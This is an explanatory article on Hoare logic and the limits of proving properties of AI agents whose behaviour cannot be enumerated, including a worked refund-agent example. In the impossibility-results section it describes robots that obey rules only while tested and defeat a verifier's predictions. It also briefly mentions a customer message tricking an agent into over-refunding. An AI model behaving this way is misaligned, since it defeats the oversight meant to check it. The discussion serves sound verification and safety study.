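# Limits of precondition and postcondition verification for systems whose behaviour cannot be enumerated

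## How preconditions and postconditions certify a program

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. Its best-known method is Hoare logic, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A proof in Hoare logic shows that if one statement, the precondition, is true before the program runs, then another, the postcondition, will be true when the program ends. For a routine that divides one whole number by another, the precondition might be that the divisor is greater than zero, and the postcondition that the routine has found the correct quotient and remainder.

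Most programmers rely on testing rather than proof. They run the program on some inputs, fix whatever goes wrong, and after enough successes come to believe that it will always work. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described testing in roughly these terms and thought that it often took up more than half of a project's time. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, even if there are infinitely many, while a test only gives information about the input that the programmer tried.

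Engineers would like equally strong guarantees for agents, which are systems that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. Today these are usually language models that call software tools. Whether preconditions and postconditions can provide such guarantees depends on what the proofs assume, which is hard to see without working through one.

### From Turing to Hoare

In June 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge called "Checking a Large Routine". *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing compared the problem to checking a long addition of five numbers. A checker who has only the numbers and their total must check everything at one sitting, because of the carries. If whoever did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can confirm the columns separately and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help checkers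 in the same way by writing down assertions about the states the machine can reach at chosen points in the routine. His example was a routine that computes factorials using only addition.

Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) made the idea fully formal. It represents a program as a flowchart and attaches a logical formula to each arrow. The method requires that if a run enters a command along an arrow whose formula is true at that moment, it leaves, if it leaves at all, along an arrow whose formula is also true. By induction on the number of commands executed, the formula on the last arrow is then true whenever the program reaches that arrow.

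Hoare took his treatment from Floyd and applied it to the text of a program. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, think this change had large effects because it opened the way to proofs about programs that are hard to draw as flowcharts, such as procedures that call themselves, and let the structure of the text guide the structure of the proof.

### States, assertions and triples

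A state is the values, at one moment, of all the variables in a description of the system. For a program with two variables, x and y, "x = 3 and y = 7" is a state. An assertion is a formula that is either true or false of any state. The assertion x > 0 is true of that state and of infinitely many others.

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, is the claim that if the assertion P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then the assertion Q holds afterwards. For example, {x > 0} x := x + 1 {x > 1} is true for whole numbers, where := stores the value on its right under the name on its left. The triple {x > 0} x := x − 1 {x > 0} is false because x can start at 1, which makes it 0 afterwards.

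In modern notation, Hoare's system for proving triples has four rules. In the table, P[x := t] means the assertion P with every x replaced by the expression t, the arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | If these hold | then this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | (nothing needed) | {P[x := t]} x := t {P} |
| Sequence | {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} | {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} |
| Consequence | P → P₁, {P₁} S {Q₁} and Q₁ → Q | {P} S {Q} |
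| While loop | {P ∧ B} S {P} | {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B} |

Hoare's rule for an assignment x := t works backwards from the postcondition. Whatever must be true of x after the assignment must be true of t before it. For 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 to hold after x := x + 1, 1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold beforehand, so x must start between 0 and 9. The rule needs only substitution, whereas Floyd's version, which ran forwards, had to carry the old value of x as an extra unknown.

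The sequence rule joins two pieces of a program if the postcondition of the first is exactly the precondition of the second. The consequence rule permits a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition than the one already proved. The while rule uses an invariant P, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves when the loop test B is true. If P holds before the loop, it still holds after any number of passes, including none. The loop stops only when B is false.

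### Hoare's division program

Hoare illustrated the rules with a program that divides x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the variables are whole numbers, zero or greater. The method is the crudest one available, which is to keep subtracting y and count the subtractions:

    r := x; q := 0;
    while y ≤ r do
        r := r − y; q := 1 + q

With x = 17 and y = 5, a run goes like this:

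| Moment | r | q | r + y·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| After one pass | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| After two passes | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| After three passes | 2 | 3 | 17 |

At this point 5 ≤ 2 is false, so the loop stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The last column never changes, because each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. So x = r + y·q in every row, and the proof relies on this invariant.

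The proof takes twelve lines. Its precondition is simply "true", which every state satisfies.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true → x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} | consequence, 1 and 2 |
| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | sequence, 4 and 3 |
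| 6 | x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r → x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q)} r := r − y {x = r + y·(1 + q)} | assignment |
| 8 | {x = r + y·(1 + q)} q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q)} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | sequence, 7 and 8 |
| 10 | {x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | consequence, 6 and 9 |
| 11 | {x = r + y·q} the whole loop {¬(y ≤ r) ∧ x = r + y·q} | while, 10 |
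| 12 | {true} the whole program {¬(y ≤ r) ∧ x = r + y·q} | sequence, 5 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 5 show that the two opening assignments make the invariant true. Lines 6 to 10 show that each pass through the loop keeps it true. Line 11 applies the while rule, and line 12 combines the two halves to prove that, when the program ends, the remainder is smaller than the divisor and x equals the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder.

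Line 6 depends on the loop test. Its right-hand side multiplies out to (r − y) + y + y·q, which equals r + y·q only if subtracting y from r and adding it back returns r. When numbers cannot go below zero, this is guaranteed only if y ≤ r, which the loop has just tested.

Lines 1 and 6 also depend on facts about arithmetic, and computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic because a machine has a largest number. Hoare listed nine axioms for the integers and observed that, for numbers from zero up, they hold whether a machine halts when a result is too large, sticks at the maximum, or wraps round to zero. The division proof uses only those axioms, so it holds on all of these machines. A proof of a program that relied on wrapping round would have to state that as an extra assumption.

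Hoare called line 12 a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program to be correct. One gap is that the postcondition does not require the program to leave x and y unchanged. The program x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0 therefore satisfies it without dividing anything, since 0 = 0 + 1·0 and the remainder 0 is less than 1.

### What happens when y is zero

The other gap appears when y = 0. The loop test becomes 0 ≤ r, which is always true. Each pass leaves r unchanged and adds one to q, so the loop never stops. Yet y = 0 satisfies the precondition on line 12, which is "true". The proof is still correct, because a triple only covers runs that finish, and no run with y = 0 does.

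A program is partially correct if every run that starts with the precondition true and ends satisfies the postcondition. Total correctness also requires every run that starts with the precondition true to end. Hoare acknowledged that he was proving only partial correctness. He pointed out that, besides looping forever, a program may fail to finish because it exceeds a limit on storage, number size or running time, and that these limits vary between machines. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it was probably better to prove partial correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning if it had to abandon the run.

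To prove that a loop terminates, one looks for a whole-number quantity that decreases on every pass and never drops below zero, since such a quantity cannot decrease forever. For division the quantity is r. Apt and Olderog's repair starts from the stronger precondition x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 and adds r ≥ 0 and y > 0 to the invariant. Since y is at least 1, each pass lowers r by at least 1, and the invariant keeps r from going negative. In the run above, r goes 17, 12, 7, 2, and then the test fails. The argument does not work when y = 0 because r does not change.

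The termination proof is as old as the rest of the method. In 1949 Turing had already asked the programmer for a quantity that decreases continually and reaches zero when the machine stops. For his factorial routine, which has one loop inside another, he offered 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where n − r tracks the outer loop, r − s the inner loop, and k the position in the flowchart. The large weights ensure that the total still falls when the outer loop advances and the inner loop restarts. He noted that the same quantity could serve as an upper bound on the running time. Floyd's paper also contains a division program, with the condition Y > 0 written in and a decreasing quantity attached.

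### Weakest preconditions

So far, the person writing the proof has chosen the precondition, but it can also be calculated. The weakest precondition of a program, for a given postcondition, is the least demanding assertion that guarantees the program will end with the postcondition true.

The weakest precondition for the assignment r := r − y to establish the postcondition r ≥ 0 is y ≤ r, where the variables here are integers that can be negative. It comes from substituting r − y for r in the postcondition, which gives r − y ≥ 0. If r = 7 and y = 5, the precondition holds and the assignment sets r to 2, but if r = 2 and y = 5, it fails and r becomes −3. The precondition "r = 100 and y = 5" would also guarantee the postcondition, but it excludes many other states that would too. Any precondition weaker than y ≤ r would allow a state in which the assignment makes r negative. The division program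 uses y ≤ r as its loop test, so it subtracts exactly when the result will be nonnegative.

Edsger Dijkstra extended this backward calculation to all program statements a few years after Hoare's paper. It is useful because it turns a question about a program into a question of logic. Proving {P} C {Q} becomes a matter of calculating the weakest precondition of C for Q, then proving that P implies it. For assignments in sequence, the calculation is pure substitution, which software can do. Loops are harder because a person or a tool has to find the invariant.

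If the arithmetical facts used in a proof are true (lines 1 and 6 in the division example), then any triple that the rules yield is also true. Logicians call this soundness. The converse, that the rules can prove every true triple, needs qualification because no proof system can derive every truth of arithmetic. Apt and Olderog report a theorem by Stephen Cook that Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about programs with while loops, provided that all the true facts may be assumed and the language is rich enough to express the intermediate assertions. In practice, a finished proof shows that the triple is true, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because the program may have a bug or the person proving it may have missed the right invariant.

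### Contracts between components

Twelve lines of proof is a lot for a program of four assignments, and nobody could verify a large system with one enormous proof. Large systems can be verified because a proof can use a triple in place of the code it describes.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained preconditions and postconditions by comparing a call from one routine to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side benefits from the other's obligation, since the client gets a prompt delivery and the courier need not accept parcels that are too heavy or unpaid for. In software, the calling routine is the client, which must satisfy the precondition, and the routine it calls is the supplier, which must satisfy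 the postcondition. A contract in this sense is a precondition and a postcondition, often with invariants, attached to a component so that others can rely on it without seeing its internals.

Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets the stated precondition is entitled to the postcondition, and the supplier cannot add requirements afterwards. A call that violates the precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, while a postcondition that fails after a proper call is a bug in the routine. Meyer held that each requirement should be either stated in the precondition or handled by the routine, but not both, so he rejected the common advice to put checks everywhere just in case. Redundant checks add complexity, which he considered the greatest threat to reliability.

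Suppose a program converts minutes into hours by calling the division routine with y = 60, under the contract whose precondition is y > 0. The proof of the calling program has to show that 60 is greater than zero. It can then use the postcondition, x = r + 60·q with r less than 60, without covering the routine's loop. If someone later replaces repeated subtraction with a faster method that meets the same contract, the caller's proof remains valid. In 1969, Hoare suggested using the proof of a subroutine as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls it, so that the proof of a large program would have the same structure as the program.

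### Proofs at scale

Most verification today relies on tools to do the tedious work. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives Hoare's program in the form that the verifier Why3 accepts. The programmer writes the precondition after "requires", the postcondition after "ensures", the invariant after "invariant" and the decreasing quantity, here r, after "variant". Why3 and similar tools then work out which logical formulas must be true for the program to be correct and pass them to an automatic solver.

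Verifying a program still takes people a lot of work. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) cites FSCQ, a verified file system that took several researchers about a year and a half, and a cluster management controller that took around two and a half person-months. Controllers verified with the same framework needed between 4.5 and 7.4 lines of proof for every line of code. Language models have begun to write the proofs and loop invariants, so Ding and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved to the specifications, the formal statements of what each function must do. This bottleneck is worse when a language model also wrote the code, because there may be no developer who knows what each function is for.

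Ding and colleagues' system, FM-Agent, has language models write the specifications too. It derives a function's specification from the functions that call it, because a description of buggy code will include the bug. The arguments a caller passes suggest the precondition, and what the caller does with the result suggests the postcondition. Ding and colleagues give an example from a C compiler that Anthropic produced with its coding agent. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword, and to save time it rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of sixteen. The list is incomplete, so the function rejects the keyword "nullptr". A specification that a model wrote from the function's own code repeated the faulty list as a requirement. The specification derived from the callers left it out, which exposed the error.

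The system works down from a program's entry points, so it normally specifies a function's callers before the function itself. When several callers expect different things, Ding and colleagues describe the merged contract as accepting any of the callers' preconditions and guaranteeing all of their postconditions. Taken literally, this demands too much. For example, one caller of an absolute-value function might pass positive numbers and expect them back unchanged, while another passes negative numbers and expects the sign to flip. No function can do both to the same number. A sound merger would require each postcondition only when its corresponding precondition holds. Ding and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration and leave the merging to the language model, which has to detect such conflicts.

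All specifications are written in ordinary English. Following the pattern of Hoare's rules, a model works through each function block by block and writes what holds after each block, which becomes the starting point for the next. For a loop, it generates a candidate postcondition first and then searches for an invariant to support it. If what holds at the end of the function does not imply the specified postcondition, the system records a possible bug. It then makes up to ten attempts to write a test that causes the whole program to misbehave, and reports only bugs triggered by a test.

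Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems that coding agents had written, totalling 277,000 lines and 8,549 functions: the C compiler, a machine-learning library, an operating system and a set of database engines. The analysis took about two days and used 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in the compiler, even though the developers of at least three of the systems had already tested them thoroughly. A stripped-down version, which wrote specifications from the code alone and asked a model directly whether the code met them, found only 57 bugs in the compiler. This version lacked both the caller-based specifications and the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

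FM-Agent does not prove programs correct, however, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that it does. It relies on a language model to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, and that judgement is not guaranteed to be sound. A failed test is strong evidence of a bug where a trusted program such as the GCC compiler was available for comparison, but elsewhere the test could only compare the program with a specification that a model had written. If the system finds nothing wrong with a function, that is some reassurance but not a proof like line 12 of Hoare's table. FM-Agent uses the form of Hoare logic to find faults at a scale that no sound verifier has reached on these systems.

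### What a triple needs

A true triple depends on a program with a known meaning, because every rule requires knowing exactly what each statement does to the state, including what the machine does when a number gets too large. Someone must also have stated a precondition, such as y > 0, and a postcondition that captures what people want from the program. The division example shows that the postcondition is easy to get slightly wrong. The program also needs an end point, because the postcondition describes only the state at that point.

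The fifth is the absence of interference. Lines 7 to 9 of the division proof depend on r keeping its value between the subtraction and the next assignment. If another program could write to r in between, line 9 would no longer follow. Hoare listed parallel execution among the things his rules did not cover. Interference can also occur within a single program. The assignment rule makes {y = 3} x := 2 {y = 3} a theorem, but if x and y name the same memory location, y ends up as 2.

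## What it means that behaviour cannot be enumerated

The behaviour of almost every agent built on a language model cannot be enumerated. An agent that handles complaints for an online shop, for example, might look up the order, ask for a photograph, refund part of the price, or do something its developers never considered. People often object to verifying agents for this reason, but "cannot be enumerated" can describe four different situations, which have very different consequences for proof.

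An agent's behaviour may be impossible to enumerate for any of four reasons. The agent may have infinitely many possible runs, it may have runs that no general procedure can predict, or it may work out its course of action only after it has started. The fourth reason is that the description on which a proof rests may omit some of the agent's actions, some of their effects, or part of the state they change. Hoare logic handles infinitely many runs without adjustment. Unpredictability and planning at runtime limit what anyone can prove, though less than people often suppose. An incomplete description is the most serious problem, because a proof about the actions it includes does not cover the ones it omits.

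### Infinitely many runs

Even Hoare's division program has infinitely many runs, one for each pair of starting values x and y, yet its proof is only twelve lines long. There is also no limit on the number of passes through its loop. Dividing a million by one, for example, takes a million passes.

A proof about every run of a program can be short because it does not have to list the runs. The while rule requires only an argument about a single pass through the loop, and that argument covers every state in which the invariant and the loop test are true.

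Enumeration can also be infeasible when the number of cases is finite. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) considers a neural network whose input has a fixed length of L bits. In principle, someone could verify it by trying all 2ᴸ inputs and checking each output. For a message of 100 characters at eight bits each, L is 800, and 2⁸⁰⁰ is more than 10²⁴⁰. So the number of runs is a poor guide to whether a proof is possible. The proof requires a rule that gives the effect of each step in any state, as Hoare's assignment rule does for assignments.

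### Runs that no procedure can predict

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a program stops when we run it, we have the answer, but one that is still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard statement of the theorem. For any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. The length of a program's text is not a semantic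 property, and anyone can measure it. "This program never refunds more than the price of the order" is semantic and non-trivial.

Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever refunds too much. For any program M and input i, we could write a new program that first runs M on i, ignores the result, and then refunds 400 on an order that cost 300. If M halts on i, the new program overpays. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the payment. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether M halts on i. No program can do that for every M and i, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property, with the two cases swapped if a program that runs forever lacks the property.

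Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly decides a non-trivial semantic property for every program, but it is still possible to prove such a property for a particular program. For example, "whenever it finishes, q and r are the correct quotient and remainder" is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program, but a twelve-line proof establishes it for Hoare's program. A checker is also possible if it sometimes answers "don't know", as practical verifiers such as Why3 do, or if it only has to be right about a restricted class of programs.

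### The limits of Hoare's own rules

The Hoare triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never finishes, whatever state it starts in, because no state satisfies "false". A procedure that could decide every triple could therefore decide which programs never finish, and that problem is undecidable.

Cook's theorem shows that Hoare's rules can at least prove every true triple about programs with while loops, provided that two conditions hold. Apt and Olderog illustrate one of these conditions with the triple {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment rule gives {0 ≠ 1} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. To finish the proof, the consequence rule needs the fact that 0 ≠ 1, which none of Hoare's rules supply. One can add a proof system for facts about numbers, but a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936 implies that no such system can derive all the truths of arithmetic and nothing false.

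Cook therefore let a proof use any arithmetical fact without proving it. He also required that the assertion language be able to describe the set of states a program can reach from any given precondition. Logicians call this kind of result relative completeness. It means that if a true triple about such a program has no proof, the cause is the arithmetic or the assertion language, not the rules for loops.

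Some programming languages lack even relative completeness. In 1979 Edmund Clarke identified five features that together make it impossible to have a sound and relatively complete set of rules in Hoare's style:

- procedures can take other procedures as parameters;
- procedures can call themselves;
- a name inside a procedure refers to whatever it meant where the programmer wrote the procedure, rather than where another part of the program calls it;
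- procedures can use variables from outside themselves;
- procedures can contain declarations of further procedures.

ALGOL 60 and Pascal had all five, and so do Python and JavaScript.

Clarke's argument uses variables that can hold only finitely many values, say 0 and 1. A machine can then check every fact about the data, so the incompleteness does not come from arithmetic. If a sound and relatively complete set of rules existed, someone could run two searches side by side for any program S. One would search all possible proofs for a proof of {true} S {false}. The other would run S from each of its finitely many starting states and wait for a run to finish. The first search succeeds if S never finishes from any starting state, and the second succeeds if it finishes from at least one, so together they would always determine whether S ever finishes. But Clarke showed that a program with the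 five features can use nested procedure calls to build a queue of unlimited length, even when each variable holds only 0 or 1. Such programs can simulate machines whose halting problem is undecidable, so no such set of rules can exist.

This result also does not rule out proofs about individual programs, or relatively complete rules for languages with fewer features. Such rules are possible if the language drops any one of the five features and bans procedures from taking themselves as parameters. The case without outside variables remained open until 1989, when Steven German, Clarke and Joseph Halpern settled it in a paper of over 90 pages.

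### Impossibility results for robots and AI systems

Several researchers have adapted Rice's theorem to autonomous machines. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021) asks whether an observer who has a robot's program can always tell whether the robot will obey given legal or ethical rules. Rice's theorem does not apply directly because it concerns programs that take an input and compute a result, whereas a robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting until it is switched off.

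The proof uses an otherwise well-behaved robot with a computation hidden inside it. In each cycle, the robot runs another 100 steps of some Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and saves its progress. If the Turing machine ever halts, the robot stops obeying the rules. An observer who could tell whether such robots always obey could therefore solve the halting problem. The construction needs unlimited memory, since the saved computation may keep growing.

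Another of their theorems does not require unlimited memory. It concerns an observer with a module that predicts, from a robot's program and situation, whether the robot's next message to another robot will be acceptable. A robot can use the same module to predict whether its own next message will be acceptable and then send a message of the opposite kind, which makes the prediction wrong. The proof applies to any deterministic module that is efficient enough for a robot to use.

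*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) also considers testing. The verifier can steer the robot through situations of its choice for a finite time before giving a verdict, and the robot can see how far the verifier has got. The paper describes a robot that obeys the rules throughout the test and then makes either verdict wrong, by breaking the rules after a "yes" and continuing to obey them after a "no".

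There is also a proof that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can even list all the robots that have a given non-trivial property. But an algorithm can go through all the proofs in any proof system and list every robot they certify. So whichever sound proof system engineers adopt, some robots with the property will have no proof of it in that system.

The troublesome robots exist because the models allow almost any program, including one with a hidden computation or a copy of the verifier. Engineers who want to prove a robot's properties would not build one like this, and the papers reach a similar conclusion. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recommend either limiting the programs that robots may run or avoiding the need to know non-trivial properties. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call for "correctness by construction", in which engineers design a system together with its proof.

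They claim too much when they take their results to rule out "ethical governors", components that stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. The module in the 2021 proof has to predict from the robot's program which message the robot will send. A governor that receives the finished message before it goes out doesn't have to predict anything, so the robot cannot defeat it by doing the opposite of what it predicted. Such a governor can work if there is an algorithm for judging the message itself. There is one for checking whether a refund is larger than the price, though there may be none for questions of ethics.

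Melo and colleagues suppose that someone has written a judge, a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can tell, for an arbitrary system, whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. But if the system always halts, engineers can run the judge on each output and replace any that fail with a harmless output that passes. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. They also suggest building systems from a finite set of parts proven to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it, which would give infinitely many systems proven to have that property.

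An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains how an agent can break the assumption that the system halts. A single response from a language model ends because the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. A developer turns the model into an agent by putting it in another loop, which may have no limit, and a judge that checks single responses does not cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the outer loop to end too. Questions about the agent then become decidable in principle, though not necessarily in a reasonable time. Melo and colleagues also point out that halting does not make a system aligned.

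Gumbau Mezquita objects that this gains too little. He grants that engineers can verify a fixed, finite configuration of an AI system at a given moment, but a system that rewrites itself could go on to become any of infinitely many others. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a theorem in 1950 showing that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

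Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about a method that would work for all statements, but a designer usually has just one statement to prove. Some statements about structures of every finite size have short proofs, much as Hoare's proof covers numbers of every size. Self-modification is a problem if the certificate depends on parts that the system can rewrite, but not if it depends only on a part that the system cannot touch, such as a limit built into a payment service.

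Even a single agent can be unpredictable. Suppose an agent runs whatever code its users supply, and the code can request refunds. No procedure can tell, for every piece of code, whether the agent will ever request a refund while running it. But if the payment service refuses any refund above the price, the agent cannot overpay, whatever the code does. There may be a simple proof that a system will stay within some limit, even when its behaviour cannot be predicted.

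### Plans that do not exist until runtime

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) argues that today's agents are new in how they produce their behaviour. He distinguishes between executing a policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions, and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired configuration, executes a policy. It compares the actual configuration with the desired one and applies corrections without human prompting, but a developer chose those corrections before deployment. An agent built on a language model can instead take a goal in ordinary English and put together a series of steps that nobody specified in advance. Foster calls the part of the agent that does this the policy generator.

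He presents the difference as a matter of degree, with four points along a line. The table sets some of his examples beside them.

| Kind of system | Example | What engineers settle before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | A robot that follows a preset path | Every action |
| Parameterized policy | A controller that adjusts itself within a fixed control law | The form of the response, but not all its numbers |
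| Planner or synthesizer | Spacecraft software that makes plans from goals | The possible states, the actions and their effects, but not the plan |
| Open-ended policy generator | A language-model agent with tools | The tools and permissions, but no complete model of what the tools do |

Planning at runtime is not new. Remote Agent, the spacecraft software in the table, was making its own plans about 25 years ago. Foster replies that a classical planner searches a model in which engineers have already specified the possible states, the effects of each action and the goal. Its hard problem is finding a sequence of actions within that model. An agent also has to decide, while acting, what the model is: which observations matter, what a tool will do, and whether it can undo an action.

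Two difficulties usually occur together in language-model agents. Their course of action does not exist until runtime, and the model of their possible actions is incomplete. A planner has only the first difficulty, because its engineers have described the effects of every action it can include in a plan. Someone could therefore prove that none of its plans will violate a given condition, even without knowing which plans it will make. An incomplete model of the actions would also undermine a proof about a fixed procedure.

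Foster says that when the policy does not exist in advance, verification shifts from the policy to its generator. The generator of a language-model agent does exist in advance, since the model is a fixed function while in use, but that function is extremely complicated. One way to avoid analysing it is to make no assumptions about it.

### Treating the agent as an arbitrary choice

If we assume the agent may take any action its tools permit, in any order, and stop at any point, we can model it as a series of arbitrary choices, which are program steps that may pick any permitted option. A proof about an arbitrary choice must hold for every permitted option.

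Computer scientists proposed programming constructs of this kind in the 1960s and early 1970s. Apt and Olderog trace the statement "S₁ or S₂", which executes one of two programs without specifying which, to a 1971 paper. A version of the weakest precondition that ignores runs that never end helps show what can be proved about this statement. This weakest liberal precondition, written wlp(S, Q) for a program S and a postcondition Q, describes the states from which every terminating run of S ends with Q true.

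Every run of "S₁ or S₂" is either a run of S₁ or a run of S₂. So all its terminating runs end with Q true exactly when the same holds for S₁ and for S₂:

    wlp(S₁ or S₂, Q) = wlp(S₁, Q) ∧ wlp(S₂, Q)

For example, let S₁ be x := x + 1, let S₂ be x := x + 5, and let the postcondition be x ≤ 10. S₁ guarantees the postcondition only if x ≤ 9 initially, and S₂ only if x ≤ 5. If the program can execute either one, both conditions must hold, so the precondition is x ≤ 5. If x were initially 7, the program could execute S₂ and end with x = 12.

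With any number of options, the weakest liberal precondition of the choice is still the conjunction of the options' preconditions. A tool that accepts any amount of money offers infinitely many options, but a single formula beginning "for every amount a" can cover them all.

An agent that acts repeatedly is a loop that makes one such choice on each pass. Hoare's while rule requires an invariant I that each pass preserves. Since a pass could be any permitted action, I must imply the weakest liberal precondition of every permitted action A for I, which means that the triple {I} A {I} must be true for every A. If even one permitted action can start with I true and end with I false, I is not an invariant.

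This makes the proof much smaller than the range of behaviour it covers. An agent with ten tools requires ten triples, however many ways it can combine them. Foster suggests defining a set of safe states and requiring that no policy the generator might produce ever leaves it, but warns that checking every policy may be intractable. With the arbitrary-choice argument, we need to check only each action. A policy can take only permitted actions, so if none of these leads out of the safe set, no policy does.

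### A refund agent

Consider an agent that handles a complaint about an order with a price of 300. The variable "refunded" records how much the customer has received so far, starting at 0. The shop wants the following condition to remain true:

    0 ≤ refunded ≤ price

The agent has one action, refund(a), which pays the customer the amount a and adds it to "refunded". The refund tool accepts a request only if a ≥ 0 and refunded + a ≤ price. Otherwise it refuses and leaves the state unchanged. No action changes the price. One run might look like this:

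| Agent's request | refunded + a | Tool's response | refunded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund(120) | 120 | accepts | 120 |
| refund(200) | 320 | refuses | 120 |
| refund(180) | 300 | accepts | 300 |
| refund(1) | 301 | refuses | 300 |

To prove that the condition is an invariant, we assume that it holds before a request. If the tool refuses, nothing changes, so it still holds. If the tool accepts, the new value of "refunded" is refunded + a, so by the assignment rule we must show that 0 ≤ refunded + a ≤ price. The left-hand inequality follows from refunded ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0, and the tool has just checked the right-hand one. The condition is true at the start, when "refunded" is 0, so it is true after any number of requests.

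Both checks are necessary. Without a ≥ 0, the agent could call refund(−50) at the start, which would charge the customer 50 and make "refunded" negative. Without refunded + a ≤ price, it could call refund(400).

The proof covers 2²⁹⁹ (about 10⁹⁰) different sequences of requests that add up to exactly 300, even counting only accepted requests for positive whole numbers. If requests for 0 are included, it covers infinitely many. The proof does not depend on how the agent decides what to request, so it still holds if the shop switches to another language model or a customer's message tricks the agent into requesting as much as it can.

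Sometimes a condition holds in every run but is not an invariant by itself. Suppose the tool performs the same checks but then adds a goodwill bonus to each accepted refund. The bonus amount is stored in a variable that starts at 0 and that no action changes, so the ceiling of 300 still holds in every run. But in a state with refunded = 280 and bonus = 50, refund(10) would pass the checks and raise refunded to 340. No run reaches that state, but the proof still has to exclude it, for example by adding bonus = 0 to the invariant.

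The shop also wants to know that an entitled customer gets paid. As a triple, the claim is that if the customer is entitled and refunded = 0 at the start, then refunded = 300 when the agent finishes. We cannot prove this if we model the agent as an arbitrary choice, because one of its options is to stop immediately. For the postcondition refunded = 300, the weakest liberal precondition of doing nothing is also refunded = 300, which is false at the start. The conjunction of the preconditions for all the options is therefore false at the start too.

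If the refund tool checked that the customer is entitled, the shop could prove that nobody else receives a refund, provided that its record of who is entitled is correct. Adding more checks would not let it prove that entitled customers are paid, because a check can only remove options from the agent, and the agent could still do nothing. To prove that they are paid, the shop would need to know something about how the agent chooses its actions, or have another component pay the customer when the agent does not.

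Suppose the agent also has a second tool, transfer(a), which pays the customer and adds a to "refunded" without checking anything. To guarantee that no transfer exceeds the ceiling, refunded + a ≤ 300 would have to be true for every a. No state satisfies this, since a transfer of 301 exceeds the ceiling even when "refunded" is 0. This one impossible condition makes the whole conjunction false, so the proof fails even if the refund tool does its checks correctly and the agent rarely uses the transfer tool. The proof would work if the transfer tool had the same two checks.

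A worse case is a transfer tool that pays the customer from a different account and does not update "refunded". The invariant involves only "refunded" and the price, and a transfer changes neither, so every triple in the proof is true. The agent can refund 300 through one tool and send another 300 through the other. The customer then receives 600 for an order that cost 300, while "refunded" stays at 300 and the invariant remains true. The proof cannot reveal the error because the state it describes does not include money paid from the other account.

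## Proving things about the agent's own program

The shop in the refund example could not prove that entitled customers get paid, because its proof assumed nothing about how the agent chooses its actions. A stronger proof would have to treat the agent as the program C in {P} C {Q}. Hoare's rules follow the structure of program text, so this is easiest when people can read the text and know what each statement does, which is possible for some agents but not for language models.

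### An agent with readable rules

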